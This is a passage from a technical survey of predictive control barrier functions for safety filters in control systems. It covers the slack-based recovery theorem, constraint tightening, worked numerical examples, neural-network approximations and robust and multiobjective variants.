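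They give no figures for the slack and do not compare it with that of other barriers, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. Still, a high penalty alone could not have produced the result, because no weight can bring the slack to zero if no admissible input meets the hard constraint. The observation fits the recursion and suggests that much of the infeasibility in barrier filters comes from barriers that classify states as safe when the available inputs cannot keep the system safe. Changing the barrier removes this cause, whereas slack only lets the filter continue after the problem has arisen. Disturbances can still cause infeasibility.

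Small slack also doesn't show that the barrier itself is accurate. With the learned filter, 98.3% of the vehicle's episodes were safe, compared with 49% for the nominal controller alone and 92% to 94% for three other learned barriers. The remaining 1.7% ended in violations even though the filter used almost no slack. When the filter used the true dynamics instead of the learned ones, the share of unsafe episodes fell to 0.5%.

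## The predictive control barrier function of Wabersich and Zeilinger

Slack keeps a one-step filter solvable, but persistent slack can keep the system outside the safe set. In 2021, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a predictive filter that provably brings the system back. At every time step, it first computes the smallest total violation of any plan over the horizon. If this minimum is zero, the filter works much like an ordinary PSF. If it is positive, the filter allows only inputs that start a plan with the smallest total violation, and the minimum then falls towards zero. This minimum depends only on the current state and meets the definition of a barrier function, hence the name predictive control barrier function (PCBF).

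### Why simple softening is not enough

The state constraints are $c(x)\le 0$. In the simplest soft planning problem, each predicted state $x_{i|k}$ has its own slack $\xi_{i|k}$ and must satisfy $c(x_{i|k})\le\xi_{i|k}$. The planner minimizes the total slack $V(x_k)=\sum_i\xi_{i|k}$.

Suppose that the plan must still end in the terminal set $\mathcal S_f$. At the next time step, the planner can shift the old plan forward and extend it with the terminal control law, as in the proof of recursive feasibility. The slack of the current state drops out, the other slacks move forward by one place, and the new last slack is zero. The new optimum is at least as good as this shifted plan, so

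$$
V(x_{k+1})\ \le\ V(x_k)-\xi^*_{0|k}.
$$

The subtracted term is the violation at the current state. If the current state satisfies the constraints, this term is zero and the shifted plan has the same total slack as the old plan.

For example, suppose a robot is at the edge of a forbidden strip 0.4 metres wide, and its charging bay, the terminal set, begins 0.1 metres beyond the strip. The robot moves at most 0.3 metres per step, so at least one step must end inside the strip, and the smallest possible violation is 0.1 metres. The total slack is 0.1 whether the robot crosses now or three steps later. A solver may therefore postpone the crossing at every time step, in which case the robot waits at the edge forever. It breaks no limit while it waits, but it never reaches a state from which the original filter has a solution.

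The hard terminal constraint causes a separate difficulty, because from some states no plan reaches $\mathcal S_f$ within $N$ steps. Softening this constraint too makes the optimization problem solvable everywhere, but the shifting argument no longer holds. The terminal control law only works inside $\mathcal S_f$, so a plan that ends outside it has no known continuation, and the next total may be larger than the last. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore consider it unclear whether a filter with simple softening recovers.

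### The slack problem and the filter problem

Their solution adds a tightening $\Delta_i$ that grows along the horizon and replaces the terminal set with a terminal barrier function $h_f$. The slack problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{PB}}(x_k)=\min\quad & \lVert\xi_{0|k}\rVert+\dots+\lVert\xi_{N-1|k}\rVert+\alpha_f\,\xi_{N|k}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & c(x_{i|k})+\Delta_i\le\xi_{i|k}\quad\text{for every step } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } N-1,\\
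& h_f(x_{N|k})\le\xi_{N|k}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The planner chooses both the inputs and the slacks. As in the ordinary PSF, the plan starts from the current state, follows the model and uses only admissible inputs. The slacks cannot be negative, and the tightening satisfies $0=\Delta_0<\Delta_1<\dots<\Delta_{N-1}$. If there are several state constraints, $c$ and $\xi_{i|k}$ are vectors and $\Delta_i$ applies to each entry. The weight $\alpha_f$ makes it expensive to end the plan outside the terminal safe set $\mathcal S_f=\{x:h_f(x)\le 0\}$. Only the input limits stay hard, since no penalty can make a motor stronger than it is. Any admissible input sequence gives a feasible solution, because one can simulate it and choose slacks large enough to cover whatever violations occur.

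The filter problem then takes the minimal slacks $\xi^*_{i|k}$ as fixed numbers and looks for the input closest to the proposed one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{i|k}}\quad & \lVert u_{0|k}-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert\\
\text{subject to}\quad & c(x_{i|k})\le\xi^*_{i|k}-\Delta_i,\quad h_f(x_{N|k})\le\xi^*_{N|k},
\end{aligned}
$$

together with the same model and input limits. The machine receives $u_{0|k}$, and at the next time step the algorithm solves both problems again.

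The plan that solves the slack problem also satisfies every constraint of the filter problem, so the filter always has an input to apply. When all slacks are zero, the filter problem is the ordinary PSF with tightened constraints. As in the one-step filter that minimizes slack first, safety takes strict priority over following the nominal controller, and the designer needs no exact penalty.

Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, point out that fixing the slacks at their minimum before solving the filter problem greatly reduces the set of inputs it can choose from. Outside the safe set, only one input may remain, in which case the nominal controller has no influence.

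### What the tightening does

The tightening has a different purpose here from the one in the 2018 filter, where it reserved room for model errors. Here it makes a violation cheaper the sooner it happens. A state that lies $i+1$ steps ahead in one plan lies only $i$ steps ahead in the next, where the constraint is less tight. After a shift, the slacks up to step $N-2$ are therefore

$$
\tilde\xi_{i|k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \xi^*_{i+1|k}-(\Delta_{i+1}-\Delta_i)\bigr).
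$$

Suppose $\Delta_i=0.005i$ and the first four slacks of a plan are $(0,0,0.2,0)$. The state two steps ahead needs a slack of 0.2 against a constraint tightened by 0.01, so it violates the real constraint by 0.19. One time step later, the same state is one step ahead, where the tightening is 0.005, and the shifted plan has slacks $(0,0.195,0,\dots)$. After another step, the system is in that state, with a slack of 0.19, and at the following step this slack disappears. The physical violation is 0.19 throughout. Without tightening, the slack would also have been 0.19 at every stage, and the planner could have postponed the violation without increasing the total slack.

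The robot at the strip now needs a slack of 0.105 to cross at once. Waiting one step would raise the total slack to 0.115, because the robot would then cross at a later step of the plan, where the constraint is stricter. The robot therefore crosses immediately.

### The terminal barrier function

The function $h_f$ must satisfy the version of the barrier condition with $h\le 0$ on the safe set, which also requires a decrease outside that set. Its domain is $\mathcal D_f=\{x:h_f(x)\le\gamma_f\}$ for some $\gamma_f>0$, so the decrease only has to be possible in a margin around $\mathcal S_f$. The set $\mathcal S_f$ must satisfy the state constraints with the largest tightening, $\Delta_{N-1}$, but $\mathcal D_f$ can include states that violate the state constraints.

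A common choice is the ellipsoid $h_f(x)=x^\top Px-1$ with a linear control law $u=Kx$. For a linear system $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$, Didier and Zeilinger compute $P$ and $K$ with a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices. It maximizes the volume of the ellipsoid under the conditions that the tightened state limits hold inside it, that $Kx$ stays within the input limits, and that

$$
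(A+BK)^\top P\,(A+BK)\preceq P,
$$

which means that $x^\top Px$ never increases under the control law. A strict inequality makes it decrease, as the margin requires. For a nonlinear car model, Didier and Zeilinger follow the procedure in the 2021 paper: they compute the function for a linear approximation around a steady speed and then verify it on the nonlinear dynamics.

The margin depends on how much input the control law leaves unused. Suppose the law uses half of the available input at the edge of $\mathcal S_f$. Doubling the state doubles $Kx$, so the same law stays within the input limits on an ellipsoid twice as wide, where $x^\top Px\le 4$ and hence $\gamma_f=3$.

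A terminal barrier function exists only for systems that can actively correct a small violation at the end of the plan. The braking car from the first section has no such function if it lacks a reverse gear, because no input can bring it back into its terminal set once it stops slightly too close to the obstacle.

### The recovery theorem

Theorem III.6 of the 2021 paper makes the following claim. If the dynamics and constraints are continuous, the relevant sets are compact, $h_f$ is a terminal barrier function as above and $\alpha_f$ is large enough, then $h_{\text{PB}}$ is itself a control barrier function. Its safe set and domain are

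$$
\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}=\{x:h_{\text{PB}}(x)=0\},\qquad
\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}=\{x:h_{\text{PB}}(x)\le\alpha_f\gamma_f\}.
$$

A system that starts in $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$ stays there. If it starts elsewhere in $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$, it converges to $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$, and if it starts close, it stays close on the way. Control theorists call this asymptotic stability of $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$.

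The proof constructs a candidate plan for the next time step and shows that its total slack is smaller than the current one. For any state in $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$, the terminal term alone cannot exceed the total, so $\alpha_f\xi^*_{N|k}\le\alpha_f\gamma_f$. It follows that $h_f(x_{N|k})\le\gamma_f$, and the plan ends in $\mathcal D_f$. The terminal barrier function therefore supplies an input $\kappa_f(x_{N|k})$ with which to extend the plan. The candidate inputs are

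$$
u_{1|k},\ \dots,\ u_{N-1|k},\ \kappa_f(x_{N|k}).
$$

They come from the solution of the filter problem, which satisfies the constraints with the same slacks as the solution of the slack problem, so the argument holds for any input from the nominal controller. The current slack $\xi^*_{0|k}$ drops out, and every other positive state slack shrinks, as in the numerical example.

What remains is the end of the plan. The old terminal state becomes the state at step $N-1$, where it has to meet the tightened state constraints or pay slack for breaking them:

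$$
\tilde\xi_{N-1|k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ c(x_{N|k})+\Delta_{N-1}\bigr).
$$

Wabersich and Zeilinger distinguish three cases. If the old terminal state lies in $\mathcal S_f$, it meets the tightened constraints and its successor also lies in $\mathcal S_f$, so the end of the new plan needs no slack. If it lies in the margin of $\mathcal D_f$ but still meets the state constraints, it needs no state slack, and the terminal slack falls because $h_f$ falls. The difficult case is a terminal state in the margin that breaks the state constraints. The terminal slack still falls, but the new plan needs a state slack that the old plan did not include.

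The weight $\alpha_f$ settles this last case. Let $\hat c$ be the largest additional slack that a terminal state in $\mathcal D_f$ can cause, and let $\epsilon_f$ be the smallest drop in terminal slack among the terminal states that cause any. The saving is at least $\alpha_f\epsilon_f$ and the added cost at most $\hat c$, so a sufficient condition is

$$
\alpha_f\ \ge\ \frac{\hat c}{\epsilon_f},
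$$

and any weight above this bound leaves a net saving. The 2021 proof omits $\Delta_{N-1}$ from the additional slack, while Didier and Zeilinger include it, as the tightened constraint requires. With the tightening included, $\mathcal S_f$ should lie strictly inside the tightened limits. Otherwise, states just outside $\mathcal S_f$ might need additional slack while the drop in terminal slack is close to zero, and the quotient might have no finite bound.

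The candidate's total slack is thus smaller than $h_{\text{PB}}(x_k)$ whenever $h_{\text{PB}}(x_k)$ is positive, and the optimal plan at the next step has no more total slack than the candidate. Convergence to zero follows by contradiction. If the total slack converged to a positive value, the system would stay in a compact region where the decrease per step has a positive minimum, so after enough steps the total would fall below that value.

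The argument uses the optimality of the new plan only to show that this plan is no worse than the shifted candidate plan. Even if the solver finds only a local optimum, the total falls as long as the solver starts from the candidate and never returns a worse plan.

### A recovery step by step

A simple example is the scalar system $x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k$ with $|u|\le 1$ and the safety limit $|x|\le 1$. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by half at each step. Beyond $|x|=2$, even the full input cannot stop the growth. Let $N=4$, $\Delta_i=0.005i$, $h_f(x)=|x|-0.5$ and $\gamma_f=1$. The set $\mathcal D_f$ then extends to $|x|=1.5$, well past the safety limit.

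The least favourable terminal state is 1.5. There the additional state slack is $1.5-1+0.015=0.515$. The full input moves the state to 1.25, which lowers the terminal slack from 1 to 0.75. The weight must therefore be at least $0.515/0.25=2.06$. With $\alpha_f=1000$ and a starting state of 1.9, the algorithm produces the following recovery if the nominal controller always proposes a zero input:

| Time step | State | Violation of the limit | Total weighted slack |
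|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.900 | 0.900 | 997.0 |
| 1 | 1.850 | 0.850 | 743.4 |
| 2 | 1.775 | 0.775 | 363.1 |
| 3 | 1.663 | 0.663 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.494 | 0.494 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.241 | 0.241 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

For the first five steps, $u=-1$ is the only input compatible with the minimal slacks. At time step 5, any input from $-1$ to about $-0.866$ avoids further slack, so the filter applies $-0.866$, the value closest to the proposed input of zero. The state then settles at 0.995, just inside the limit, because the nominal controller never moves it closer to zero.

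The total falls steeply between time steps 2 and 3 because the plan now reaches $\mathcal S_f$, which removes the heavily weighted terminal slack. The physical violation changes little between these steps. The size of $h_{\text{PB}}$ is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a state is, although its sign and its decrease are reliable.

### Safe, recoverable and feasible states

The theorem involves three sets of states. The original feasible set contains the states from which the planning problem has a solution with hard, untightened constraints and terminal set $\mathcal S_f$. The PCBF's safe set $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$ lies inside it, because a plan that meets the tightened constraints also meets the original ones. The domain $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$ contains the states from which the theorem guarantees recovery, some of which may violate the constraints.

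In the one-dimensional example, $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$ and the original feasible set both run from −1 to 1, while $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$ runs from about −1.90 to 1.90. Lowering the weight $\alpha_f$ shrinks the domain because the state slacks on the way back then take up a larger share of the permitted total. With $\alpha_f=10$, the domain ends at about 1.85. With a very high weight, the domain includes nearly every state from which the system can reach the interior of $\mathcal D_f$ within the horizon, however much it violates the state constraints on the way. Full input would bring the system back from 1.95, but this state lies outside the domain when the horizon is four steps. Extending the horizon to six steps brings it inside.

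The effect of tightening depends on how close the system must come to the limit late in the plan. Suppose that the braking car uses a 30-step horizon and $\Delta_i=0.005i$ metres. A car at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop, but a plan without slack must also end 0.145 metres short of the obstacle. If the obstacle is between 10 and 10.145 metres away, the problem with hard constraints has a solution, but the slack problem still returns a positive total slack. As with the quadratic penalties in one-step filters, positive slack does not prove that the hard constraints are infeasible.

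The hard filter accepts some states that the tightened one does not, and these usually belong to $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$. For a single constraint, the total slack needed to cover the tightening is at most $\sum_i\Delta_i$, which is 0.95 with 20 steps and $\Delta_i=0.005i$. If $\alpha_f=1000$, these states are in the domain as long as $\gamma_f$ is at least 0.00095. The filter then steers the system away from them towards the smaller safe set, even though they were already safe.

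### Simulations

Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the algorithm in two simulations. One used an unstable linear system with a horizon of 20 steps, $\Delta_i=0.005i$ and $\alpha_f=1000$. The other used a kinematic car model, which describes the geometry of the car's motion and leaves out tyre forces. The car had to stay within 2 metres of a reference line. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead in 50 steps of 0.05 seconds, with $\Delta_i=0.004i$ and $\alpha_f=10^5$.

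If the lateral limit is in metres, the tightening reduces it by about 10%, to 1.804 metres, at the last constrained step of the plan. The terminal weight has a larger effect. A terminal slack of 0.001 is penalised as much as 100 metres of lateral slack summed over the plan, so the planner will leave the permitted corridor by a wide margin if necessary to end in the terminal safe set. This order of priorities is sensible if a brief excursion is harmless and loss of control is not, but a designer who sets $\alpha_f$ very high to satisfy the theorem is also choosing these priorities.

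Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested recovery in a similar way in a later paper with nearly the same title, *Predictive Control Barrier Functions: Bridging model predictive control and control barrier functions*. They simulated an unstable linear system with two states, each limited to ±1, inputs of up to 1.5 and a horizon of 10 steps. They chose random starting states outside the state limits where the nominal controller's input exceeded what the actuator could deliver. They used the two-stage algorithm with their own slack problem, which has no tightening, and every plotted trajectory converged to the safe set.

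In their nonlinear example, the terminal set was a single point, the origin, but planning 10 steps ahead gave a safe set that nearly matched the largest invariant set they computed for comparison. A hand-designed barrier function that respected the input limits covered only states up to about 0.05 in a coordinate whose limit was 0.3. All these simulations used the same model to plan and to simulate the system, so they illustrate the theorem under its own assumptions and give no evidence about real machines.

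### How long and how deep a violation can be

Asymptotic convergence means that the state approaches the safe set, with no time limit for reaching it. The shifting argument gives a time limit if every plan reaches $\mathcal S_f$ without slack and the tightening grows by $\delta$ per step, because each time step then reduces the total slack by at least $\delta$ or brings it to zero. With the car's $\delta=0.004$ metres, a plan with ten states that each need 0.1 metres of slack has a total of 1 metre, so the limit is 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds. Recovery will usually be much faster, because several slacks shrink at once and the current violation drops out of the total. A larger $\delta$ shortens the limit but shrinks the safe set.

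*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) describes a method that fixes in advance when the system returns to safety. The designer chooses a curve for the barrier value's rise back to its safe level, and the controller makes the barrier value follow it exactly. An optimization adjusts the shape of the curve to the input limits. The deadline is only useful if the actuators are strong enough to meet it, whereas the PCBF lets recovery take as long as necessary.

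The PCBF limits violations only through its initial value, $h_{\text{PB}}(x_0)$. Its value falls at each time step by at least the violation at the current state, so the violations over the whole recovery cannot add up to more than $h_{\text{PB}}(x_0)$. This bound can be very loose. In the one-dimensional example, the violations add up to 3.9, while the bound is 997. The designer also cannot set a maximum size for a single violation, because a hard cap on the slack could again make the optimization problem infeasible.

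A violation may grow before it shrinks. For example, a car that has just left its lane while pointing outwards moves further out as it turns back. The theorem permits this because only the total violation over the plan has to fall. Recovery therefore suits limits that a system can exceed and survive, such as a lane boundary or, in an example from Didier and Zeilinger, the temperature range of a chemical reactor. It doesn't help when the limit is the surface of a wall, because the first violation is already a collision.

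### Model errors and further disturbances

The theorem assumes that the system follows the model exactly once recovery begins. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set but leaves it in $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$, the filter brings it back, provided that no further disturbance occurs. Didier and Zeilinger note that the original formulation implies perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

The strict decrease gives some protection against small errors. Since $h_{\text{PB}}$ is continuous, a small disturbance changes it only a little, and at some distance from the safe set the decrease can outweigh this change. The protection is weakest near the edge of the domain. At a state of 1.9 in the example above, full input reduces the state by only 0.05 per step. A constant disturbance of 0.06 would move the state to 1.91, then to 1.925 and eventually past 2, where no input can bring it back.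 At 1.2, the same disturbance would have little effect, because full input reduces the state by 0.4. A robust version has to include such disturbances in the planning problem.

### Recovery without tightening

Huang and colleagues show that a filter can return to safety without any tightening. They use the simple slack problem from the beginning of this section, with a hard terminal set, and start from the inequality $V(x_{k+1})\le V(x_k)-\xi^*_{0|k}$. Since $V$ cannot be negative, the sum of the violations $\xi^*_{0|k}$ over time is finite, so the violations must tend to zero. They conclude that the system converges to the largest invariant set that lies within both the constraints and the feasible set of the soft problem.

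That set can be larger than the feasible set of the hard problem, which explains why their result is compatible with the failure of simple softening. The robot that waits forever at the forbidden strip never reaches its charging bay, but it can stay within the limits indefinitely, so by that standard it has nothing to recover from. Wabersich and Zeilinger's standard requires it to return to a state from which a hard plan to the terminal set exists, and the tightened PCBF makes it cross the strip to get there. The stronger convergence guarantee thus forces a real violation of 0.1 metres that the simpler filter could have avoided.

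Whether that is an improvement depends on what the terminal set represents. If it is only the part of the safe region for which the designer found a proof, the system gains nothing by crossing the strip. If the system has to reach the terminal set, for example because its battery is running down, then postponing the crossing forever is a failure.

Huang and colleagues also measured how tightening affects the safe set in their linear example. With $\Delta_i=0.005i$, the safe set coincided with the one without tightening. With $\Delta_i=0.05i$, which lowers a limit of 1 by 0.45 at the last constrained step, the safe set approximated the largest invariant set less well. In this example, a small tightening therefore gives the strict decrease that the recovery theorem needs with little effect on the safe set. Their own filter avoids the choice of tightening but gives up the soft terminal constraint,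 so its slack problem has no solution from some states.

### Other functions with the same name

Several other papers use the term "predictive control barrier function" for constructions that do not minimize slack. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control*, start from the path the system would follow without intervention. Their function takes the worst predicted violation on this path and subtracts a margin that grows with the time left before the path becomes unsafe. The controller therefore corrects the path only when a predicted violation is near in time. It computes the current input with a small quadratic program instead of solving a nonlinear planning problem, but it does not guarantee that the input stays within the actuator's limits.

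*Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2025) uses prediction to correct for a simplified model. The designer finds a barrier function for the simple model, and simulations of the full system determine how much stricter the barrier condition must be. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) instead simulates a fixed backup controller and checks whether it brings the system to a known safe set without violating the constraints. A guarantee for one of these functions does not carry over to the others, and only the slack-based ones have the recovery results described here.

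## Neural and robust versions of the predictive control barrier function

The PCBF filter solves two planning problems at every time step, which takes too long for a fast machine. In *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) simulated a car that needs a new command every 50 ms. Solving the two problems took about 176 ms on average. In that time, the car travels almost 0.9 metres at its target speed of 5 m/s.

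The proposed remedy is to solve the slack problem in advance for many states and train a neural network on the results. While the car is driving, a one-step filter uses the network in place of both planning problems. This saves time but introduces approximation error. A separate 2025 extension keeps the online planning and makes the recovery guarantee hold under persistent disturbances.

### Learning the smallest total violation

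If the smallest total slack, $h_{\text{PB}}$, were available as a formula, a one-step filter could use it directly as its barrier function:

$$
\min_{u\in\mathbb U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_{\text{PB}}(f(x,u))-h_{\text{PB}}(x)\le-\Delta h(x),
$$

where $\Delta h(x)$ is the required decrease. The planning horizon no longer affects the size of the problem. For a car with two inputs and a horizon of 50 steps, the filter chooses two numbers instead of 100.

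In general, the predictive control barrier function $h_{\text{PB}}$ has no explicit formula, but solving the slack problem gives its value at any chosen state. Didier and colleagues introduced the method of training a neural network on these values to approximate the function. They approximate $h_{\text{PB}}$ rather than the filter's output because $h_{\text{PB}}$ is continuous, while the output can jump when the state changes slightly.

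Their example was the full-size kinematic car from the 2021 paper. They solved the slack problem for 8.9 million states with a total slack up to 100, and for another 2 million from a region 1.2 times as large as the permitted one. With their weight $\alpha_f=1000$ and margin $\gamma_f=0.01$, the domain $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$ ends at a total slack of 10, so the sampling range extended beyond the states from which the theorem guarantees recovery. The network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and took about four hours to train.

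The heavy terminal weight makes the values to be learned range over several orders of magnitude, but the filter requires the most accuracy where they are close to zero. Didier and colleagues therefore used a Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so the largest values don't dominate training.

### Choosing the required decrease

The filter also needs a value for $\Delta h(x)$. Many functions would satisfy the theory for the exact PCBF, but none is easy to compute, and a decrease that is possible for the exact function may be impossible for the network's approximation $\hat h$. Didier and colleagues therefore require the largest decrease that any admissible input can achieve:

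$$
\Delta\hat h(x)=\max_{u\in\mathbb U}\ \bigl[\hat h(x)-\hat h(f(x,u))\bigr].
$$

The input that attains this maximum always satisfies the constraint, so the filter always has a feasible input. However, finding the maximum requires a second small optimization, and the constraint leaves the nominal controller very little freedom. Inside the exact safe set, many inputs keep $h_{\text{PB}}$ at zero, and the filter could choose freely among them. But a network's output is never perfectly constant, so the constraint forces the filter to pursue even tiny decreases. To avoid these unnecessary interventions, Didier and colleagues allow the decrease to fall short of the maximum by a small tolerance $\delta_{\text{tol}}$, which they set to $10^{-6}$ in their simulations.

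They also tested a simpler rule that requires $\hat h$ to halve at every step. It needs only one optimization and interferes less with the nominal controller, but it can make the problem infeasible. In the one-dimensional recovery from the previous section, for example, full input from the state 1.9 reduces the total slack only from 997 to 743, far short of halving it.

In simulation, both rules brought the car back from outside its lane even though the nominal controller was deliberately destabilizing. The original algorithm always took at least 72 ms, so it missed the 50 ms deadline every time. With the larger network, the filter averaged 5.3 ms under the maximal-decrease rule and 3.5 ms under the halving rule.

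### What approximation error does to the guarantee

Suppose the network is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ anywhere in $\mathcal D_{\text{PB}}$. Some input lowers the exact value by at least $\Delta h(x)$. Since the network may be wrong at both the current and the next state, the same input lowers $\hat h$ by at least $\Delta h(x)-2\epsilon$. The filter picks an input that does at least this well according to the network, apart from the tolerance. Translating back to the exact value costs another $2\epsilon$, so

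$$
h_{\text{PB}}(x_{k+1})-h_{\text{PB}}(x_k)\ \le\ -\Delta h(x_k)+4\epsilon+\delta_{\text{tol}}.
$$

The exact value is guaranteed to decrease wherever the available decrease exceeds $4\epsilon+\delta_{\text{tol}}$. The available decrease tends to zero near the safe set, so the guarantee does not hold within some distance of the boundary. Didier and colleagues prove that for small enough $\epsilon$, the system converges to a neighbourhood of $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$.

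In the one-dimensional example, a network error of at most 0.1 is only 0.01% of the largest value in the recovery, and four times this error is 0.4. At the state 1.494, full input lowers the total slack by 0.50, which is more than 0.4, so progress is still certain. At 1.241, the state still violates the safety limit by 0.24. The total slack there is also 0.24 and cannot fall by more than that, so the bound allows it to rise by 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16.

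A larger tightening $\Delta_i$ offers some protection because it shrinks $\mathcal S_{\text{PB}}$, leaving a buffer between this set and the edge of the original, untightened filter's feasible set. If the neighbourhood fits into this buffer, the system still returns to states from which a plan satisfying the hard constraints exists. Didier and colleagues also suggest running the original filter as usual and using the network only for recovery when the hard-constrained problem has no solution.

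These results are useful only if the bound $\epsilon$ is known. By the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently accurate network exists, but training may not find it. The error reported for the 2022 experiments is an average over the training data, which is a poor guide to the worst case. Networks with a smaller average error brought the car closer to its permitted region, and with a large error the car no longer returned to it. Didier and colleagues mention that a bound could be estimated from fresh samples. With 999 samples, conformal prediction would give a bound that holds for the next random state with a probability of 99.9%, but $\epsilon$ must bound the error at every state, and a filter does not visit states at random.

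### What changed in the 2024 version

The exact PCBF is zero throughout its safe set, and the 2022 network could output only positive numbers, so the sign of its output did not show whether a state was safe. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, the 2024 version of the method, extends the function to negative values inside the safe set. In the one-dimensional example, the exact function is zero from −1 to 1, and a network with an error of 0.01 might output either sign anywhere in that interval. If the training values fall to −0.5 in the middle, for example, the same error can change the sign only in a narrow band near the boundary. The filter can then accept a proposed input after evaluating the network once, if the predicted next state has a value of zero or less.

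The theory also became stronger. It now covers small disturbances to the exact algorithm and treats the network's error in a similar way. The result is input-to-state stability with respect to the approximation error. With $d_k$ for the distance to the safe set at time $k$, this property has the form

$$
d_k\ \le\ \beta(d_0,k)+\sigma(\bar\epsilon),
$$

where $\beta$ tends to zero over time, $\sigma$ grows with the largest error $\bar\epsilon$, and $\sigma(0)=0$. The 2022 theorem said only where the system ends up, whereas this bound also limits how far it can stray on the way. A perfect network would recover the original guarantee.

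Stability of this kind still allows small excursions from the safe set. Ruling them out would require the set of states with $\hat h(x)\le 0$ to be invariant, meaning that from each state in the set, some admissible input keeps the next state in the set. A small approximation error does not guarantee this. For example, if a car can stay safe only by braking fully, a tiny error can make $\hat h$ positive at the state that full braking leads to.

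Other filters can also lose their guarantees when a network replaces the exact computation. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) start from a known convex invariant set. Their barrier function is based on the factor by which this set must be scaled for its boundary to pass through the current state. The resulting quadratic program guarantees constraint satisfaction and recovery under bounded disturbances, and a single parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes before the system reaches the boundary. They also offer a learned approximation for tight time limits, but state that the formal guarantees apply only to the exact version.

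### Planning with persistent disturbances

Didier and Zeilinger's robust formulation drops the assumption that the system follows the model exactly. The dynamics become $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k)$, where the disturbance $w_k$ can take any value in a known bounded set $\mathcal W$ at each step.

The planner works with a nominal state $z$ and a nominal input $v$, for which the disturbance is zero. A feedback law $\kappa$ keeps the real state close to the nominal one. The designer has to find this law together with an error set $\mathcal E$ such that an error $x-z$ that starts in $\mathcal E$ stays there for every disturbance in $\mathcal W$. The slack problem minimizes the same weighted sum as before, but its constraints now have to hold for every error $e\in\mathcal E$:

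$$
\begin{aligned}
& x_k-z_{0|k}\in\mathcal E,\qquad z_{i+1|k}=f(z_{i|k},v_{i|k},0),\\
& v_{i|k}+\kappa(e)\in\mathbb U,\qquad c(z_{i|k}+e)\le\xi_{i|k}-\Delta_i && \text{for all } e\in\mathcal E,\\
& h_f(z_{N|k})\le\xi_{N|k},\qquad \xi_{i|k}\ge0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

A filter problem with the slacks fixed at their minimum follows, as in the original algorithm, and the machine receives $u_k=v_{0|k}+\kappa(x_k-z_{0|k})$.

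The recovery proof carries over almost unchanged. For any disturbance, the next real state differs from the planned state $z_{1|k}$ by an error in $\mathcal E$, so the shifted plan is still admissible and its total slack does not depend on the disturbance. Didier and Zeilinger conclude that the safe set remains asymptotically stable despite a new disturbance at every step.

For the scalar system $x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k+w_k$ with $|w_k|\le0.06$, the feedback $\kappa(e)=-1.5e$ cancels the old error, so only the latest disturbance remains and $\mathcal E$ runs from −0.06 to 0.06. Without feedback, the error could grow to 6.8 after ten steps, exceeding the safety limit of 1. The feedback uses up to 0.09 of the available input, which leaves 0.91 for the planner.

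With this reduced input, the planner can keep the nominal state from growing only if it is below $0.91/0.5=1.82$, so the real state must be below 1.88, compared with 2 for the undisturbed system. The state 1.9, from which a constant disturbance of 0.06 drove the system out of the original filter's domain, is therefore no longer recoverable. The safe set still runs from −1 to 1, because the plan may start up to 0.06 closer to the centre than the real state.

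In this example, the margins exclude only states from which the disturbance could prevent recovery. With several state variables, they usually also exclude states from which recovery is always possible. An ellipsoidal error set, for instance, tends to include combinations of errors that cannot occur, and the planner must leave room for all of them. However, the margin does not grow with the horizon, unlike the margin in an earlier robust filter that Didier and Zeilinger cite for comparison.

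The designer still has to supply $\mathcal W$ and find a suitable $\mathcal E$, which is hard for nonlinear systems. Didier and Zeilinger's design for a car covers every lateral position, but only headings, speeds and steering angles within their limits, so the proof does not cover a car that starts its recovery at a heading beyond the 35-degree limit.

### Trading speed of recovery for performance

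The two-stage algorithm gives minimizing the total violation strict priority over the primary objective, such as low fuel consumption, passenger comfort or closeness to a proposed input. Didier and Zeilinger's multiobjective version still requires recovery, but not the smallest violation at every step. It optimizes the primary objective in a single problem, with the slacks as decision variables and a limit on their total.

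Let $H_k$ be the total weighted slack of the plan chosen at time $k$, and $\tilde H_{k+1}$ that of the same plan after shifting it forward and extending it with a known terminal control law. The next plan must satisfy

$$
H_{k+1}\ \le\ \tilde H_{k+1}+c_\alpha\,(H_k-\tilde H_{k+1}),\qquad 0\le c_\alpha<1 .
$$

If the old plan has a total of 1.0 and the shifted plan has a total of 0.8, then $c_\alpha=0$ limits the next total to 0.8 and $c_\alpha=0.5$ limits it to 0.9. The two-stage algorithm would require the minimum, which might be 0.3. The problem stays feasible because the shifted plan meets the limit, and the total keeps falling because $c_\alpha$ is below 1. Didier and Zeilinger prove convergence to the same safe set for every permitted $c_\alpha$, but their theorem for this version does not show that a system starting close to the set stays close.

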